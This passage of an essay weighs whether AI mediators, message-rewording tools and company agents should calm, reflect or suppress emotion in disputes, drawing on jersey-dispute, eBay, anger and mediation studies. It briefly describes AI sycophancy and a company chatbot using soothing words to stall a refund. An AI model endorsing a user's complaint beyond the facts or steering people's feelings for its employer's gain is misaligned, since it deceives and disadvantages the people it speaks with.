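# Should AI Surface or Suppress Emotion in Human Conflicts?

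## The choice an AI faces when an argument heats up

AI systems now take part in many arguments between people. Some mediate disputes, some reword hostile messages before they go out, some answer angry customers or people who have lost a social network account, and some advise one side during the quarrel. Most current ones are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write replies. When a person gets angry, an AI can try to calm them, restate the feeling in their message, keep to practical matters, or treat the anger as a complaint that somebody ought to answer. Which of these it should do is debatable, and the answer may depend on whom the AI is working for.

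*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) is a large collection of recorded disputes over a basketball jersey. Pairs of strangers play the buyer and seller in a text chat. The buyer has paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant jersey for a terminally ill nephew who loves the player, but the one that arrives is for a player the buyer has never heard of. The seller refuses a refund because all sales are final. The buyer posts a review calling the seller a liar and a crook, and the seller posts one calling the buyer a fraud. The quarrel is hard because the two are briefed differently, so both believe they are being honest and have good reason to think the other is not. The buyer reads that the website promised a Bryant jersey and that the seller has since deleted the name. The seller reads that the listing never named a player and that this customer has had trouble with another shop before.

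In one recorded chat, the buyer threatens more bad reviews and the seller loses patience. The seller writes that the buyer is wrong and lying, adds "I will contact every seller and let them know about you", and rules out a refund or an apology. The same message ends with a take-it-or-leave-it offer that each side take down its review of the other. The buyer swears at the seller, the seller calls the buyer a thief, and the chat ends in an impasse, with one party walking away without an agreement.

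### Four replies

Suppose an AI had been reading along and could send one message straight after the seller's outburst.

The AI could try to calm things down by saying, "Nobody has to decide anything this minute. Let's leave the accusations out for now and see what can still be fixed." Calming, or de-escalation, means trying to reduce the anger in an exchange by soothing, delaying, rewording or turning to practical terms. The buyer writes next and now has a chance to reply with something other than an insult. But the conversation has moved past the threat to contact other sellers without the seller withdrawing it, and a buyer who is worried about it may immediately bring it up again.

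The AI could reflect the seller's feeling: "You're furious, and I think being called a liar and a crook in public is a big part of it. Is that right?" Reflecting means saying back a feeling without judging whether it is justified. The seller gets the next turn and can confirm the guess or correct it (perhaps the seller is upset because they suspect the buyer is only after a discount). Meanwhile, the buyer watches the AI attend to the person who just made a threat, and may want the same attention.

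The AI could leave the anger alone and list what is open: "Four points remain: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review, and whether either of you apologises. The seller offers to remove one review in exchange for the other. Buyer, do you accept?" The buyer can now give a short answer and is less likely to miss the offer, which came at the end of a tirade. But the list leaves out the accusation of lying. If the quarrel is really about that accusation, the parties will either drop it or raise it again when they discuss apologies.

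The AI could instead ask the seller, "What did the buyer do that you think was wrong, and what would put it right?" To answer, the seller has to make a claim instead of a threat, probably that the listing never promised Bryant and that the buyer's review publicly said it did. The buyer will deny this, and they will then be arguing about what the website said on the day of the sale. A saved copy of the page might settle that. Without one, the AI may have restarted the quarrel at its most bitter point.

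Surfacing means bringing a feeling, or the complaint behind it, into the open so that it can be dealt with. Reflecting the feeling and asking about the wrong both do this. Suppression means keeping a feeling from being expressed. Calming the seller isn't necessarily suppression, because the seller may really cool down, but it becomes suppression if the seller stays furious and only stops saying so.

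It is hard to tell from the chat whether that has happened, because what a person feels (felt emotion) can differ from what their message shows (expressed emotion). Hale and colleagues record only the parties' expressed anger. An LLM scores the wording of each message for anger, compassion and four other emotions, and participants report afterwards whether they and the other side expressed frustration. A polite message may come from a calm seller or an angry one. At least one company markets a tool for keeping felt emotion out of messages. OurFamilyWizard, whose app separated parents use to write to each other, promises that its *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant* will produce neutral messages "no matter how you felt when you wrote the original version".

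An AI should also take care to reflect a person's feelings without endorsing their complaint, or their view of the other side, as right. Saying "you feel cheated" reflects the feeling, while "you were cheated" endorses the complaint. In the jersey dispute, an endorsement would be a claim about what the website said, and an AI that has read only the chat has no basis for making one. This mistake is easy to make because an endorsement can sound like sympathy. For example, "Anyone would be angry at being lied about" assumes that the person was lied about. An AI is more likely to make this mistake if it is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise its user more than the facts warrant.

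Neutrality usually means favouring neither party, but in a stricter sense it means taking no notice of emotion at all. An AI that reflects the seller's anger and then the buyer's is neutral only in the first sense. Nor does strict neutrality guarantee the ordinary kind, since an AI could ignore everybody's feelings and still favour the seller by putting "all sales are final" at the top of its list as though it were a settled fact.

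### Why a dispute is not a haggle

The jersey conflict is more than a negotiation over $75, as a definition from the sociology of law helps explain. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps by which a bad experience turns into a dispute. A person recognises that something has injured them (naming), holds someone else at fault for it (blaming, which makes the injury a grievance), and then takes the grievance to whoever is responsible and asks for a remedy (claiming). A dispute exists once the other side rejects the claim in whole or in part. A compromise offer counts as a rejection, as does a delay that the claimant takes for resistance.

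The buyer goes through all of this with the parcel. The seller does too with the review, because it does harm, the buyer wrote it, the seller wants it removed, and the buyer refuses. These are two connected disputes, and each has a claimant who is sure of being right. *Grievances and Legitimacy*, a comment on the work of Felstiner and others, makes that conviction part of the definition of a dispute, in which each party claims to be entitled to something. Two people who want the same thing may fight over it, but they do not have a dispute if neither claims a right to it.

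Deal-making concerns a future agreement, while a dispute concerns a relationship that has already gone wrong. As Hale and colleagues point out, a customer who dislikes one car dealer's terms can try another dealer. The parties to a dispute can't resolve it by switching to someone else. A bad review, for example, stays up even if the buyer goes to another seller. This is one reason to be careful with advice from research on bargaining, where showing anger can signal to the other side that it has reached a limit and must concede. In a dispute, the other side tends to take anger as another accusation.

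Disputes still involve bargaining. Before the chat, each participant divides 100 points among the issues according to how much they matter, and the final score depends on how much of each the participant gets. A buyer who puts 70 points on the refund and 30 on an apology scores 35 for a partial refund and no apology. If the seller cares mostly about the review, a refund in exchange for its removal serves both of them well. The score gives researchers one measure of how good a settlement is, but it doesn't count being believed, which may be what the buyer wants most.

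Escalation here means a run of exchanges in which each side answers hostility with more hostility. Pruitt (2007), in *Social Conflict*, uses the word more broadly for any move to heavier tactics, such as from a request to a demand, from a demand to an angry statement, or from an angry statement to a threat. One person can do that alone, like the chair of a straying meeting who ends up pounding the table. When two sides do it in response to each other, Pruitt calls the result a conflict spiral. Each hostile act gives the other side a new grievance, which then justifies the next hostile act. The jersey dispute goes from a refusal to a review, then to a counter-review, a threat of more reviews, and a threat to warn every seller on the site, by which point it is barely about the money.

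According to Pruitt, most such sequences die down fairly quickly, but some do not. At a Kentucky coal mine between 1978 and 1980, miners held 27 wildcat strikes, managers fired miners and took the union to court, 115 miners spent a night in jail, and bomb threats and sabotage followed. In conflicts that run out of control, each side often believes it is only defending itself against the other's aggression, so neither feels responsible for stopping. This is a problem for an AI that wants to calm people, because someone who thinks they are defending themselves hears a request to cool down as a request to stop defending themselves.

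### Where the AI stands

In the four replies, the AI was visible to both parties and represented neither. An AI can also be in three other positions, and the same words have different effects in each.

An AI between the parties acts as a mediator, a third party who helps people reach their own agreement and cannot impose one. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had an AI mediate the jersey dispute. They told it to let the parties resolve things themselves if they could, and to step in over problems such as personal attacks, deadlock or misunderstanding. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, split the mediation of online flame wars into two steps. The model first judges how fair and how heated a conversation is, then writes messages to guide the participants towards a resolution. The judging can cause trouble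 if the participants notice it. Couples may come to see a chatbot as a referee and compete for its ruling, which Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, give as a reason for not building one.

Other systems work with only one party. A user of *ConflictLens* (2025) uploads screenshots of a quarrel with a romantic partner, and the system rates both people's behaviour and sorts each into a style such as "avoidant" or "hostile". Only the user is there to correct the ratings. Many people use ordinary chatbots in a similar way. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* mentions drafting messages after a conflict and softening their tone. Long before chatbots, Felstiner and his colleagues noticed that lawyers hold a similarly powerful position. A client talks a problem over with a lawyer and comes away believing that the opponent acted in bad faith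 and was not just mistaken. This changes the dispute, and the opponent may not know it. A seller who asks a chatbot whether the jersey customer sounds like a cheat could come to see the customer differently in the same way.

An AI can also work on messages before the recipient reads them. SpeakSoftly, a chat application that Chan and colleagues built for couples, holds back a draft when it detects verbal aggression and suggests a revision. On request, it also helps users work out what each of them feels and needs. Its suggestions follow Nonviolent Communication, the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg's method of stating observations, feelings, needs and requests without blame. OurFamilyWizard's tool also works on the sender's draft, and the sender can ignore it. BestInterest, another app for separated parents, filters and neutralises charged incoming messages before the user sees them, and it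 doesn't require the other parent's agreement. With such a filter, the jersey buyer might read only the seller's offer and never learn of the threat. That could save the settlement, but it would also leave the buyer unprepared if the seller carried out the threat.

In the last role, the AI is an agent for one party, usually a company, and speaks for the side the other person is angry with. If the jersey shop's own chatbot writes "nobody has to decide anything this minute", the message may give the buyer time to calm down, or it may be a way to stall until the buyer gives up on the refund. Emotional steering means changing what someone feels in order to change what they decide or do. Mediators and advisers can do it too, but an agent's employer stands to gain directly from the result.

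### Three settings

In a moderation appeal, a user contests a platform's decision to remove a post or restrict an account. Meta (2026) announced a worldwide rollout of an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram, and says its tasks include explaining content decisions, setting out appeal options and tracking appeals. The assistant therefore acts for the company whose decision the user is disputing. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform and can also turn to a certified outside body (European Commission, *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*). The Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints to the platform, so platforms cannot leave them to automation alone (article reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Yet Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning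 accounts* that people whom Meta's AI has banned by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Meta employees quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* say mistakes are harder to fix than before; the company answers that users can appeal.

The jersey dispute is a typical customer dispute, with a modest sum, a stranger, and a policy that one side regards as final. The AI may act for the shop or for a service that handles disputes between shops and customers. Vertin (2024), writing on a law school's blog, describes dispute software such as Smartsettle and Modria, which gathers information from the parties and facilitates much as a mediator would.

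Family mediation helps relatives, often separating couples, agree on matters such as money and the care of children. The parties usually have to keep dealing with each other afterwards, for example to arrange school holidays. In the experience of Riverdale Mediation, a family practice, a court ruling produces a winner and a loser and seldom ends the quarrel. Its mediators use the naming, blaming and claiming steps in their first meetings to find out what is driving each client, and they try to stay curious and not judge anyone.

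## The case for calming people down

Mediators have long seen anger as an obstacle. C. W. Moore's textbook *The Mediation Process* gives the mediator the job of "neutralizing" it and turning the parties towards the specific issues in dispute. The reasoning is that someone writing in anger is thinking about getting even, so they lose sight of what they wanted and misjudge what the other side wants. The reader sees an accusation and answers in kind, which can start the kind of conflict spiral Pruitt describes. Giving way then feels like admitting guilt, and one of them leaves the discussion. If this is right, an AI that calms people down helps both of them, including the one with the better case, who usually gains more from a settlement than from an argument.

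Friedman, Anderson and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* that this advice rested on little direct evidence. Most of the support came from bargaining games and laboratory studies of aggression, where nobody had a real complaint. Researchers have since studied actual disputes and thousands of simulated ones.

### Anger answered with anger

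In the jersey disputes, about 18% of the chats between two humans ended in impasse. Hale and colleagues compare this with 3.5% in a set of deal-making chats about a camping trip, which an overlapping group of researchers had gathered in much the same way. The jersey task provokes more anger than the camping task, but it also differs in other ways. For example, it gives the two sides conflicting facts, which alone could make agreement harder.

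Comparing the jersey disputes with each other is more informative. Buyers tend to start out angrier than sellers, whether or not they reach an agreement. In the chats that end in impasse, the sellers respond angrily and the buyers get angrier, whereas in those that end in agreement, the sellers mostly don't respond with anger and the buyers' anger fades.

Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, studied 2,025 of these disputes and found a similar pattern. Overall, 19% failed, but the rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes where the parties reported the most frustration and 6% in the quarter where they reported the least. Sellers who reached agreement also showed more compassion at the start, and their buyers seemed to return it.

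The sellers' calm may not have caused the deals, because nobody assigned sellers to be calm. Staying pleasant is easier for a seller who has already decided to give a refund than for one who is determined to refuse someone with a sick nephew. Willingness to settle could have produced both the calm and the agreement. Participants also reported their frustration after the dispute was over, and someone whose counterpart has just walked out may remember the whole conversation as more frustrating than it was.

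Some of the impasses may also have been sensible. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3, in proportion to how many of their 100 points they secured, but they got 70 cents if they reached no agreement. An agreement worth 23 points or fewer therefore paid less than an impasse. For example, a buyer who put 70 points on the refund and 30 on an apology would gain no points from a seller who offered only to have both reviews removed, so the buyer would do better to leave. A calmer chat would have helped only if it led to a better offer.

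### Real complaints on eBay

Friedman and colleagues had the advantage of studying real disputes, between eBay users who took their quarrels to an online company called SquareTrade. Users who couldn't settle by themselves could pay $15 for a mediator. Before the mediator got involved, SquareTrade passed the complainant's opening comments to the other party, who could respond. From an initial 681 cases, the researchers dropped 217 in which the parties only wanted to change a reputation score, 93 in which the other party never responded, and 16 with an unclear ending. Of the remaining 355, 42% settled.

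To measure anger, the researchers used software to calculate the percentage of words in each opening comment that appeared on a list of angry words, such as "hate" and "pissed". The method is crude (it would count "I hate to bother you" as angry and miss most sarcasm), but it showed that angrier complaints tended to draw angrier replies, with a correlation of 0.49, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between an angry complaint and settlement was much weaker, at −0.11. After the researchers allowed for the other party's reputation, each extra percentage point of angry words, or one more angry word in a hundred-word complaint, went with 41% lower odds of settling.

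The complainant's anger seems to have made settlement less likely by provoking anger in the other party. Once the researchers' model included the other party's anger, adding a direct link from the complainant's anger to settlement didn't improve the model. The researchers had also expected an angry complaint to make the other party less willing to suggest a solution, but they found no significant effect. If the harm does come through the angry reply, an AI could help the person who is about to answer and leave the complaint as it is. The jersey disputes fit this explanation, since their outcomes were also associated with how the seller responded to a buyer who was already angry.

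Only 4% of complainants opened by proposing a way to settle the matter, such as a refund in exchange for the removal of bad feedback. Those who did tended to get a constructive reply and were more likely to settle. This is some support for calming people by turning their attention to practical terms, an approach that doesn't require anyone to feel better first.

However, an angry complaint did not reduce the chance of settlement when the other party already had a bad reputation on eBay. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that anger would raise the chance in these cases, because a trader with poor ratings has more to lose if an impasse leads to another. The estimate was in that direction but could have been due to chance. They also suggest that traders with bad reputations may have known they were partly to blame. Under either explanation, the advice to calm down seems better suited to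 disputes with a trader whose reputation is secure than with one who already has poor ratings.

Several of the same researchers studied SquareTrade again in *Sticks and Stones* (Brett, Olekalns and colleagues, 2007), using 386 disputes. Disputes settled less readily when people expressed negative emotion or gave orders, both of which threaten the other side's "face", the respect a person wants from others. They settled more readily when people explained what had caused the problem. An explanation can still contain a serious complaint. A buyer who writes "The parcel arrived on the 9th and the shirt has the wrong name on it" gives the seller a problem to fix, while "you people are thieves, send my money now" is mostly an accusation to deny.

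### When anger wins concessions

The best-known evidence against calming people down is *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004), which found that people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one.

In the first of their three experiments, which van Kleef (2004) describes in full in *Emotion in social conflict*, 128 students in Amsterdam negotiated the sale of a consignment of mobile phones. Each believed the buyer was another student, but it was a computer program that made everyone the same series of offers. Between rounds, the sellers read what the buyer was supposedly thinking. Some read "this offer makes me really angry", others read that the buyer was happy with the offer, and the rest read only what the buyer planned to offer next. Over six rounds, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points for the angry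 buyer, 173 for the one who showed no emotion and 122 for the happy one.

Sellers who faced an angry buyer got angrier themselves and liked the buyer less, but they still made concessions. The second experiment showed that people did this because they took anger as a sign that the other side was close to its limit, and they adjusted their demands to avoid losing the deal. Anger made no difference when the buyer was already making large concessions, because people then had no need to guess the buyer's limit.

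These results conflict less with the eBay results than they seem to. The phone sellers could change their offers but couldn't reply to the buyer's anger, so the two sides couldn't escalate by trading accusations. The sellers also believed the buyer didn't know they could see these remarks, which made the anger look like honest information rather than an attack. And the phone buyer was angry about a price, while a jersey buyer who writes "you lied to me" is angry about what the seller did, and a seller who gives in to that seems to admit lying.

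Being angry also makes it harder for negotiators to spot a good trade, even though an angry opponent may be worth appeasing. *Conflict Management*, from the Program on Negotiation, describes a study in which negotiators who felt angry and had little compassion for each other found fewer deals that left both sides better off. They got no more for themselves either, and were less keen to work together again.

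Still, calming someone can weaken their bargaining position. The phone sellers gave way because they feared losing the deal, and the eBay traders with poor ratings had more reason than most to fear an impasse. An AI that softens an angry customer's messages to a shop with a terrible reputation might remove the customer's only leverage. The argument for calming people is strongest when both sides can retaliate and neither is much afraid of the other.

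### Letting off steam

Many people would object that anger builds up like pressure in a boiler, and that a person who doesn't release it will eventually explode. This view, which draws on Freud and Breuer's account of catharsis, implies that an AI should let people rant before it tries to calm them.

Bushman (2002), in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, tested whether venting increases or reduces anger in 600 American students. Each student wrote an essay on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student, who did not exist. A third of them then hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about the critic and looking at a photograph said to be of that person. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The rest sat quietly for two minutes. Everyone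 filled in a questionnaire about their mood and had a chance to blast the critic with loud noise through headphones.

The students who punched the bag while thinking of their critic ended up the angriest and gave the most aggressive blasts. If the boiler theory were right, they should have been the calmest. The students who just sat there were the least aggressive. Bushman argues that hitting things while thinking about an enemy is practice at being aggressive and keeps the anger fresh.

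A later review found much the same across 154 studies with 10,189 participants. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) compared activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, with activities that stir it up, such as jogging or hitting a bag. The calming activities reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 of a standard deviation on average, a fairly large effect in psychology. According to *It Might Be Time to Rethink How We Handle Anger*, a news article about the review, activities that raised arousal had little or no effect, and jogging may make anger worse.

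A chatbot that tells an angry user to let it all out, then asks for more details about how awful the other person is, is uncomfortably similar to the punching bag with the photograph in Bushman's experiment. But Bushman's students never told the critic what was wrong with the marks, and the critic never answered, so the experiment doesn't show that people should keep complaints to themselves. Bushman also cites an older review in which Geen and Quanty concluded that expressing anger can lower physical arousal if the person directs it at whoever provoked them and doesn't expect retaliation. The second condition is hard to meet in a live quarrel.

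### Calming a message before it goes out

Much of the software that tries to calm people intervenes before they send a message. It generally warns the writer, slows them down or suggests other words, and some tools combine these.

A warning tool runs the draft through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. If the classifier rates the draft as hostile, the writer sees a notice and can edit the message, delete it or send it anyway. Some tools also analyze the conversation, because a sentence that is harmless on its own can provoke a hostile reply when an exchange is already tense. An early example was ConvoWizard, which Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil presented in *Thread With Caution* (2022). It estimated how likely an online discussion was to turn uncivil, showed the user this estimate and updated it as they typed a reply. In a trial on a discussion platform,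 the researchers switched the warnings off some of the time for comparison. Most participants said the tool helped them notice tension they might have missed and made them reconsider their replies.

A simpler option is for the software to hold the message for a minute or an hour, during which the sender can change or cancel it. Bushman's quiet group gives some reason to think that a short wait can work better than venting, but those students had nothing in front of them to dwell on. Someone who spends the hour rereading the other person's insults is dwelling on that person, as the angriest group did. A delay should work better if the software also hides the conversation.

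Rewording tools intervene the most, since they propose what the person should say. In 2023, Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef described LLMediator, an experimental platform that used GPT-4 to make inflammatory messages more constructive and could also draft messages for a mediator. They tried it on examples but did not measure whether it led to more settlements. Everyday products such as Grammarly and Apple Intelligence now offer similar suggestions about tone.

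Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026), in *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone*, tested both whether people accept such advice and how it affects the reader. They built their own assistant so that they would know exactly how it worked. A language model, trained on about 1,150 messages that people had labelled by tone, judged whether a draft sounded positive, negative or neutral. The assistant advised writers who sounded negative to sound friendly, to make a good impression, and writers who sounded positive to sound assertive, to get a better offer. Writers of neutral drafts could get either suggestion. In one version, the assistant also highlighted the word that contributed most to the unwanted tone. Writers decided whether to change anything and did the rewriting themselves.

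In two experiments with 1,532 people in Britain, participants imagined haggling with a bicycle repair shop and wrote it a message about its offers so far. Just under half changed the message after getting advice. People took the advice more often when the assistant had read their draft than when it gave a standard recommendation regardless of what they had written. Among those the AI told to sound friendlier, only 51% to 59% changed their message, depending on the version and the experiment. The scenario told participants to be tough negotiators, so the rates may be higher in other settings. But someone in a real quarrel may be less open to such advice than someone imagining one, and the people who most need a voluntary tool are probably the most likely to ignore it.

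In a third experiment, 408 people took the shop's side and rated the messages, without knowing that an assistant had been involved. They agreed that the friendlier versions were friendlier, and their willingness to work with the customers who sent them rose from about 3.8 to about 4.6 on a nine-point scale. The advice to sound assertive backfired, because readers were less willing to make concessions after the tougher versions than after the originals. Their ratings fell from 5.2 to 4.7 when the AI had tailored the advice and from 5.2 to 4.2 when it had not.

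The opposite happened to the Amsterdam phone sellers. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that anger wins concessions when readers treat it as information about the sender's limits, and loses them when readers take offence, which is more likely if the anger seems fake or out of place. A customer who acts tougher because a computer recommended it could easily come across that way.

These results favor calming tools, but they cover only a reader's first reaction to a single message, and nobody in the study negotiated a settlement. The main analysis of the friendlier versions measured the impression they made rather than concessions, so it doesn't show whether friendliness gets the customer a cheaper repair. The data are also from 2023, when the researchers' assistant could highlight a word but left the writer to replace it. Current LLMs can rewrite the whole message in a second, which probably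 makes people more likely to accept the change but may also make them less likely to notice what the new version leaves out.

Tone is also only part of how a dispute escalates. In one jersey chat that Rakshit and colleagues reproduce, the seller offers $50 for the return of the shirt and the buyer politely asks for the full $75. The buyer has a screenshot of the listing, the seller calls this a lie, and the buyer proposes to post the screenshot with a review. When the seller threatens to report the buyer for fraud, the buyer announces a report to the Attorney General and the Consumer Protection Bureau, and the seller walks away. The buyer never swears, so a tool that looks for rude words would have approved all of the buyer's messages.

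### Is the anger gone or only hidden?

The obvious objection to these tools is that they suppress emotion. A seller who accepts a polite rewording may still be furious and take it out on the buyer in some other way.

Psychologists distinguish suppression, which means hiding a feeling, from reappraisal, which means changing how one sees an event so that it provokes less feeling. An angry buyer who types a polite "thank you for your reply" is suppressing. If the buyer instead wonders whether the seller honestly believed the listing was for a plain jersey, that is reappraisal, and the buyer may have less anger to hide.

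Butler, Egloff and colleagues compared suppressing emotion with reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation in a way that makes it less upsetting, in *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression* (2003). Pairs of women who didn't know each other discussed an upsetting film. In the first of two experiments, the researchers told some of the women to hide their emotions, told others to reappraise the film, and let the rest behave naturally. The partners did not know about these instructions. Suppression disrupted the conversation and raised the partner's blood pressure, while reappraisal did neither. In the second experiment, suppression also damaged the rapport between the women and made them less interested in becoming friends.

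This is a serious warning for any AI that tells people to hide their feelings, but it may not apply fully to a reworded message. The women were face to face, where someone who hides her emotions can seem cold or absent. The reader of a text message can't see a blank expression. If the wording is warm, the reader may never suspect that anything is missing, and so may avoid the stress that Butler and colleagues measured. But the sender is still angry, and the reader doesn't know how bad things are.

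*A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel, Slotter and colleagues, 2013) tested reappraisal in 120 married couples over two years. Every four months, the spouses rated their marriage and wrote about their most significant recent disagreement. In the second year, half of the couples also did a seven-minute writing exercise three times. They described the disagreement from the point of view of a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone, and thought about how to take that view in future arguments. Marital quality fell in both groups during the first year. In the second year, it stopped falling among the couples who did the exercise but kept falling among the others. The couples who did the exercise also became less distressed about their conflicts, which seemed to explain the benefit.

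The researchers assigned the couples at random, so this is stronger evidence that calming can help than anything in the jersey or eBay data. An AI could also easily copy the exercise. It could ask the writer how a well-meaning outsider would describe the quarrel, then let them write the message themselves instead of offering a politer version. However, the couples did the exercise when they weren't arguing. Both spouses also took part and presumably wanted to keep their relationship, whereas two strangers arguing over a $75 jersey may see no reason to make the effort.

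Reappraisal can also mislead. A jersey buyer who tries to see the dispute as an outsider would may decide that the seller made an honest mistake. If that is true, the buyer drops an undeserved grudge. But if the seller quietly deleted Bryant's name from the listing after the sale, the buyer has given up a correct belief that the seller was dishonest.

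## The case for naming feelings out loud

A buyer who reasons their anger away may also stop asking what caused it. Many mediators would rather start with the anger. They think that what people get emotional about shows what they care about, and that a mediator who doesn't know what each side cares about can't help them find terms both will accept. They also doubt that people can discuss terms properly while still waiting for somebody to notice how they feel.

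Gehris (2005), in *Good Mediators Don't Ignore Emotion*, told New Hampshire lawyers that disputes always involve emotion, though it is often hidden. Duffy, in *Empathy, Neutrality And Emotional Intelligence*, argues that unexpressed feelings get in the way of work on the problem. CEDR's *Emotion in Mediation* (2026) treats emotion, alongside law and money, as a normal part of even commercial cases, since businesses are run by people. According to Hale and Gratch, most of the professional mediators Douglas and Coburn surveyed in 2014 encouraged people to express emotion freely.

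In *Exploring the Significance of Emotion for Mediation Practice*, Picard and Siltanen (2013) give a reason to name feelings. They call emotion "the pathway to discovering the values that are threatened" in a conflict. Their tradition, insight mediation, assumes that people fight when they think something they value is in danger, so the mediator asks questions to find out what it is. For example, a jersey seller who rages about a bad review may be worried about the shop's reputation, and offering a smaller refund won't help with that.

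The mediator wants to find out what the anger is about and then move on. This is different from encouraging people to rant, which made Bushman's students angrier. But the survey shows only what mediators do, not whether it works. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Mediating from the Neck Up* (2013) complains that even mediators who take emotion seriously get little guidance from their professional bodies on handling it.

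### Reflecting, step by step

Reflecting can be broken into five steps: hear the feeling, name it tentatively, let the person correct you, link the feeling to a need, and return to the issue. A failed jersey dispute that Hale and Gratch reproduce shows where these steps might have helped. People played the seller and the mediator, and an LLM played the buyer. When the mediator asked, the seller agreed to give a full refund if the buyer returned the shirt, but complained that the buyer had posted a dishonest review without contacting the shop first, and wanted the review taken down and an apology. The buyer agreed to the return, which settled the money, but wanted the seller's review removed too and wouldn't apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then wrote "I don't negotiate with customers like this", and the buyer walked away.

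An AI mediator stepping in just after the seller offered the refund would first have to work out what the seller was upset about. The seller wrote "my issue is" twice, once about not being contacted and once about the review, but never about the cost of a refund.

The AI could then name the feeling: "You sound upset that, as you see it, the first you heard of this was a public review. Is that right?" The question at the end is important. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016) classified the mediator's remark "it's hard to see him sick, is that right?" as a reflection, but classified almost the same remark as the mediator's opinion if it began with "Clearly".

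The words "as you see it" also matter. Plaintiff Magazine's *Emotions in Mediation* suggests answering the complaint "She never notified us" with "You are frustrated that, since you were not notified", followed by the consequences. This names the feeling, but it also endorses the claim that she never notified them. Words like "betrayed" and "cheated" cause the same problem because they describe what somebody else did as well as how a person feels. "Upset" or "worried" is safer when the facts are in dispute.

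The seller can then correct the AI, perhaps by replying, "I'm not upset, I'm worried. People read those reviews." The correction helps because an upset seller may want an apology most, while a worried one may care more about getting the review removed.

An AI that reads only text can't hear a person's voice or see their face, so it will sometimes name the wrong feeling. A furious person who is told they sound "a little hurt" may become more furious. Across six studies in *Emotional Acknowledgment* (Yu, Berg and Zlatev, 2021), people put more trust in someone who acknowledged another person's emotion, with a remark such as "You seem upset", than in someone who didn't. Mistaking a pleasant feeling for an unpleasant one still earned more trust than ignoring it, but mistaking an unpleasant feeling for a pleasant one did not.

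These results are mildly reassuring, but they concern relationships at work rather than a mediator between two opponents. They also provide less evidence about mistaking one unpleasant feeling for another, such as fear for anger. Asking "Is that right?" lets the person correct a wrong guess in one message. After that, the AI should probably use the person's own word for the feeling, because a second wrong guess would suggest that it wasn't listening.

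The fourth step links the feeling to a need: "So what matters most is that new customers can trust your shop?" A need is easier to work with than a demand because there is usually more than one way to meet it. The buyer wouldn't apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake, but could still protect the shop's name by removing the review or adding that the seller had given a full refund.

Finally, the AI returns to the issue by asking, "You both accept a return for a full refund. What could happen to the two reviews so that the shop isn't harmed and the buyer isn't called dishonest?" MWI, a mediation organisation, says that summarising a feeling can acknowledge it while bringing people back to the issue. Before asking about the reviews, the AI would also need to reflect the buyer's feelings. A buyer who won't apologise until the seller admits a mistake may mainly want the seller to accept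 that the buyer wasn't lying.

Nobody can know whether this would have saved the deal. But in a final message, the seller called the buyer "one of many who try to get over on small businesses", which suggests that the refund was no longer the obstacle.

### How mediators use emotion

*Naming emotions in dispute mediators’ strategic maneuvering* (Greco, Cigada and Jermini-Martinez Soria, 2024) analysed seven role-played mediations in French and found that mediators named emotions in two ways. They made explicit the unpleasant emotion at the root of the conflict and, usually towards the end, described how the parties' feelings had improved during the session. Naming emotions helps clarify what the conflict is about and treats the parties as people who can argue for themselves. It also makes the emotion part of the argument, so the parties can discuss the reasons for it.

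An AI should be careful when it points out progress in a conflict. Saying "You were both ready to leave, and now you've agreed on the refund" may encourage people to continue. But if the AI says they now feel better while the seller is still angry behind polite messages, the seller may feel pressured to pretend.

*Facilitating Conflict Transformation* (Jameson, Bodtker and Linker, 2010) identified five ways to bring emotion out, based on eight simulated mediations of a workplace conflict. Mediators can treat a feeling as legitimate, ask people to identify what they feel, challenge them when they avoid talking about their feelings, paraphrase the emotion, or ask each person to consider the other's feelings. Challenging avoidance is the riskiest for an AI, since some people avoid the subject for good reasons. Like the French sessions, these were role plays, so they are better evidence of what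 mediators do than of how people with a real grievance respond.

For most of these mediators, talking about feelings is a way to reach a settlement. Bush and Folger go further in *The Promise of Mediation*, their book on transformative mediation. They think conflict makes people feel powerless and become self-absorbed, and that mediation should reverse both effects. People should regain the sense that they can decide for themselves, which Bush and Folger call empowerment, and become able to acknowledge the other person's perspective, which they call recognition. The mediator follows the conversation wherever the parties take it, reflects what they say without toning it down, and doesn't push for a settlement, although one may follow.

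A transformative mediator could therefore be content if a jersey seller understands why the buyer is upset, thinks it over, and still refuses the refund, though the buyer, who wants $75 back, may not be. Transformative mediation probably makes more sense for people who have to keep dealing with each other, such as separated parents. It also conflicts with rewording software, which removes the strong emotion that a transformative mediator would deliberately keep.

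### What reflecting did in Maryland's courts

The best evidence on reflecting comes from two studies in Maryland, where researchers sat in on real mediations and measured how much of each mediator's talk was reflecting, asking for solutions, giving opinions and so on. They then compared this with how the cases turned out, trying to allow for the parties' attitudes and how hostile they were.

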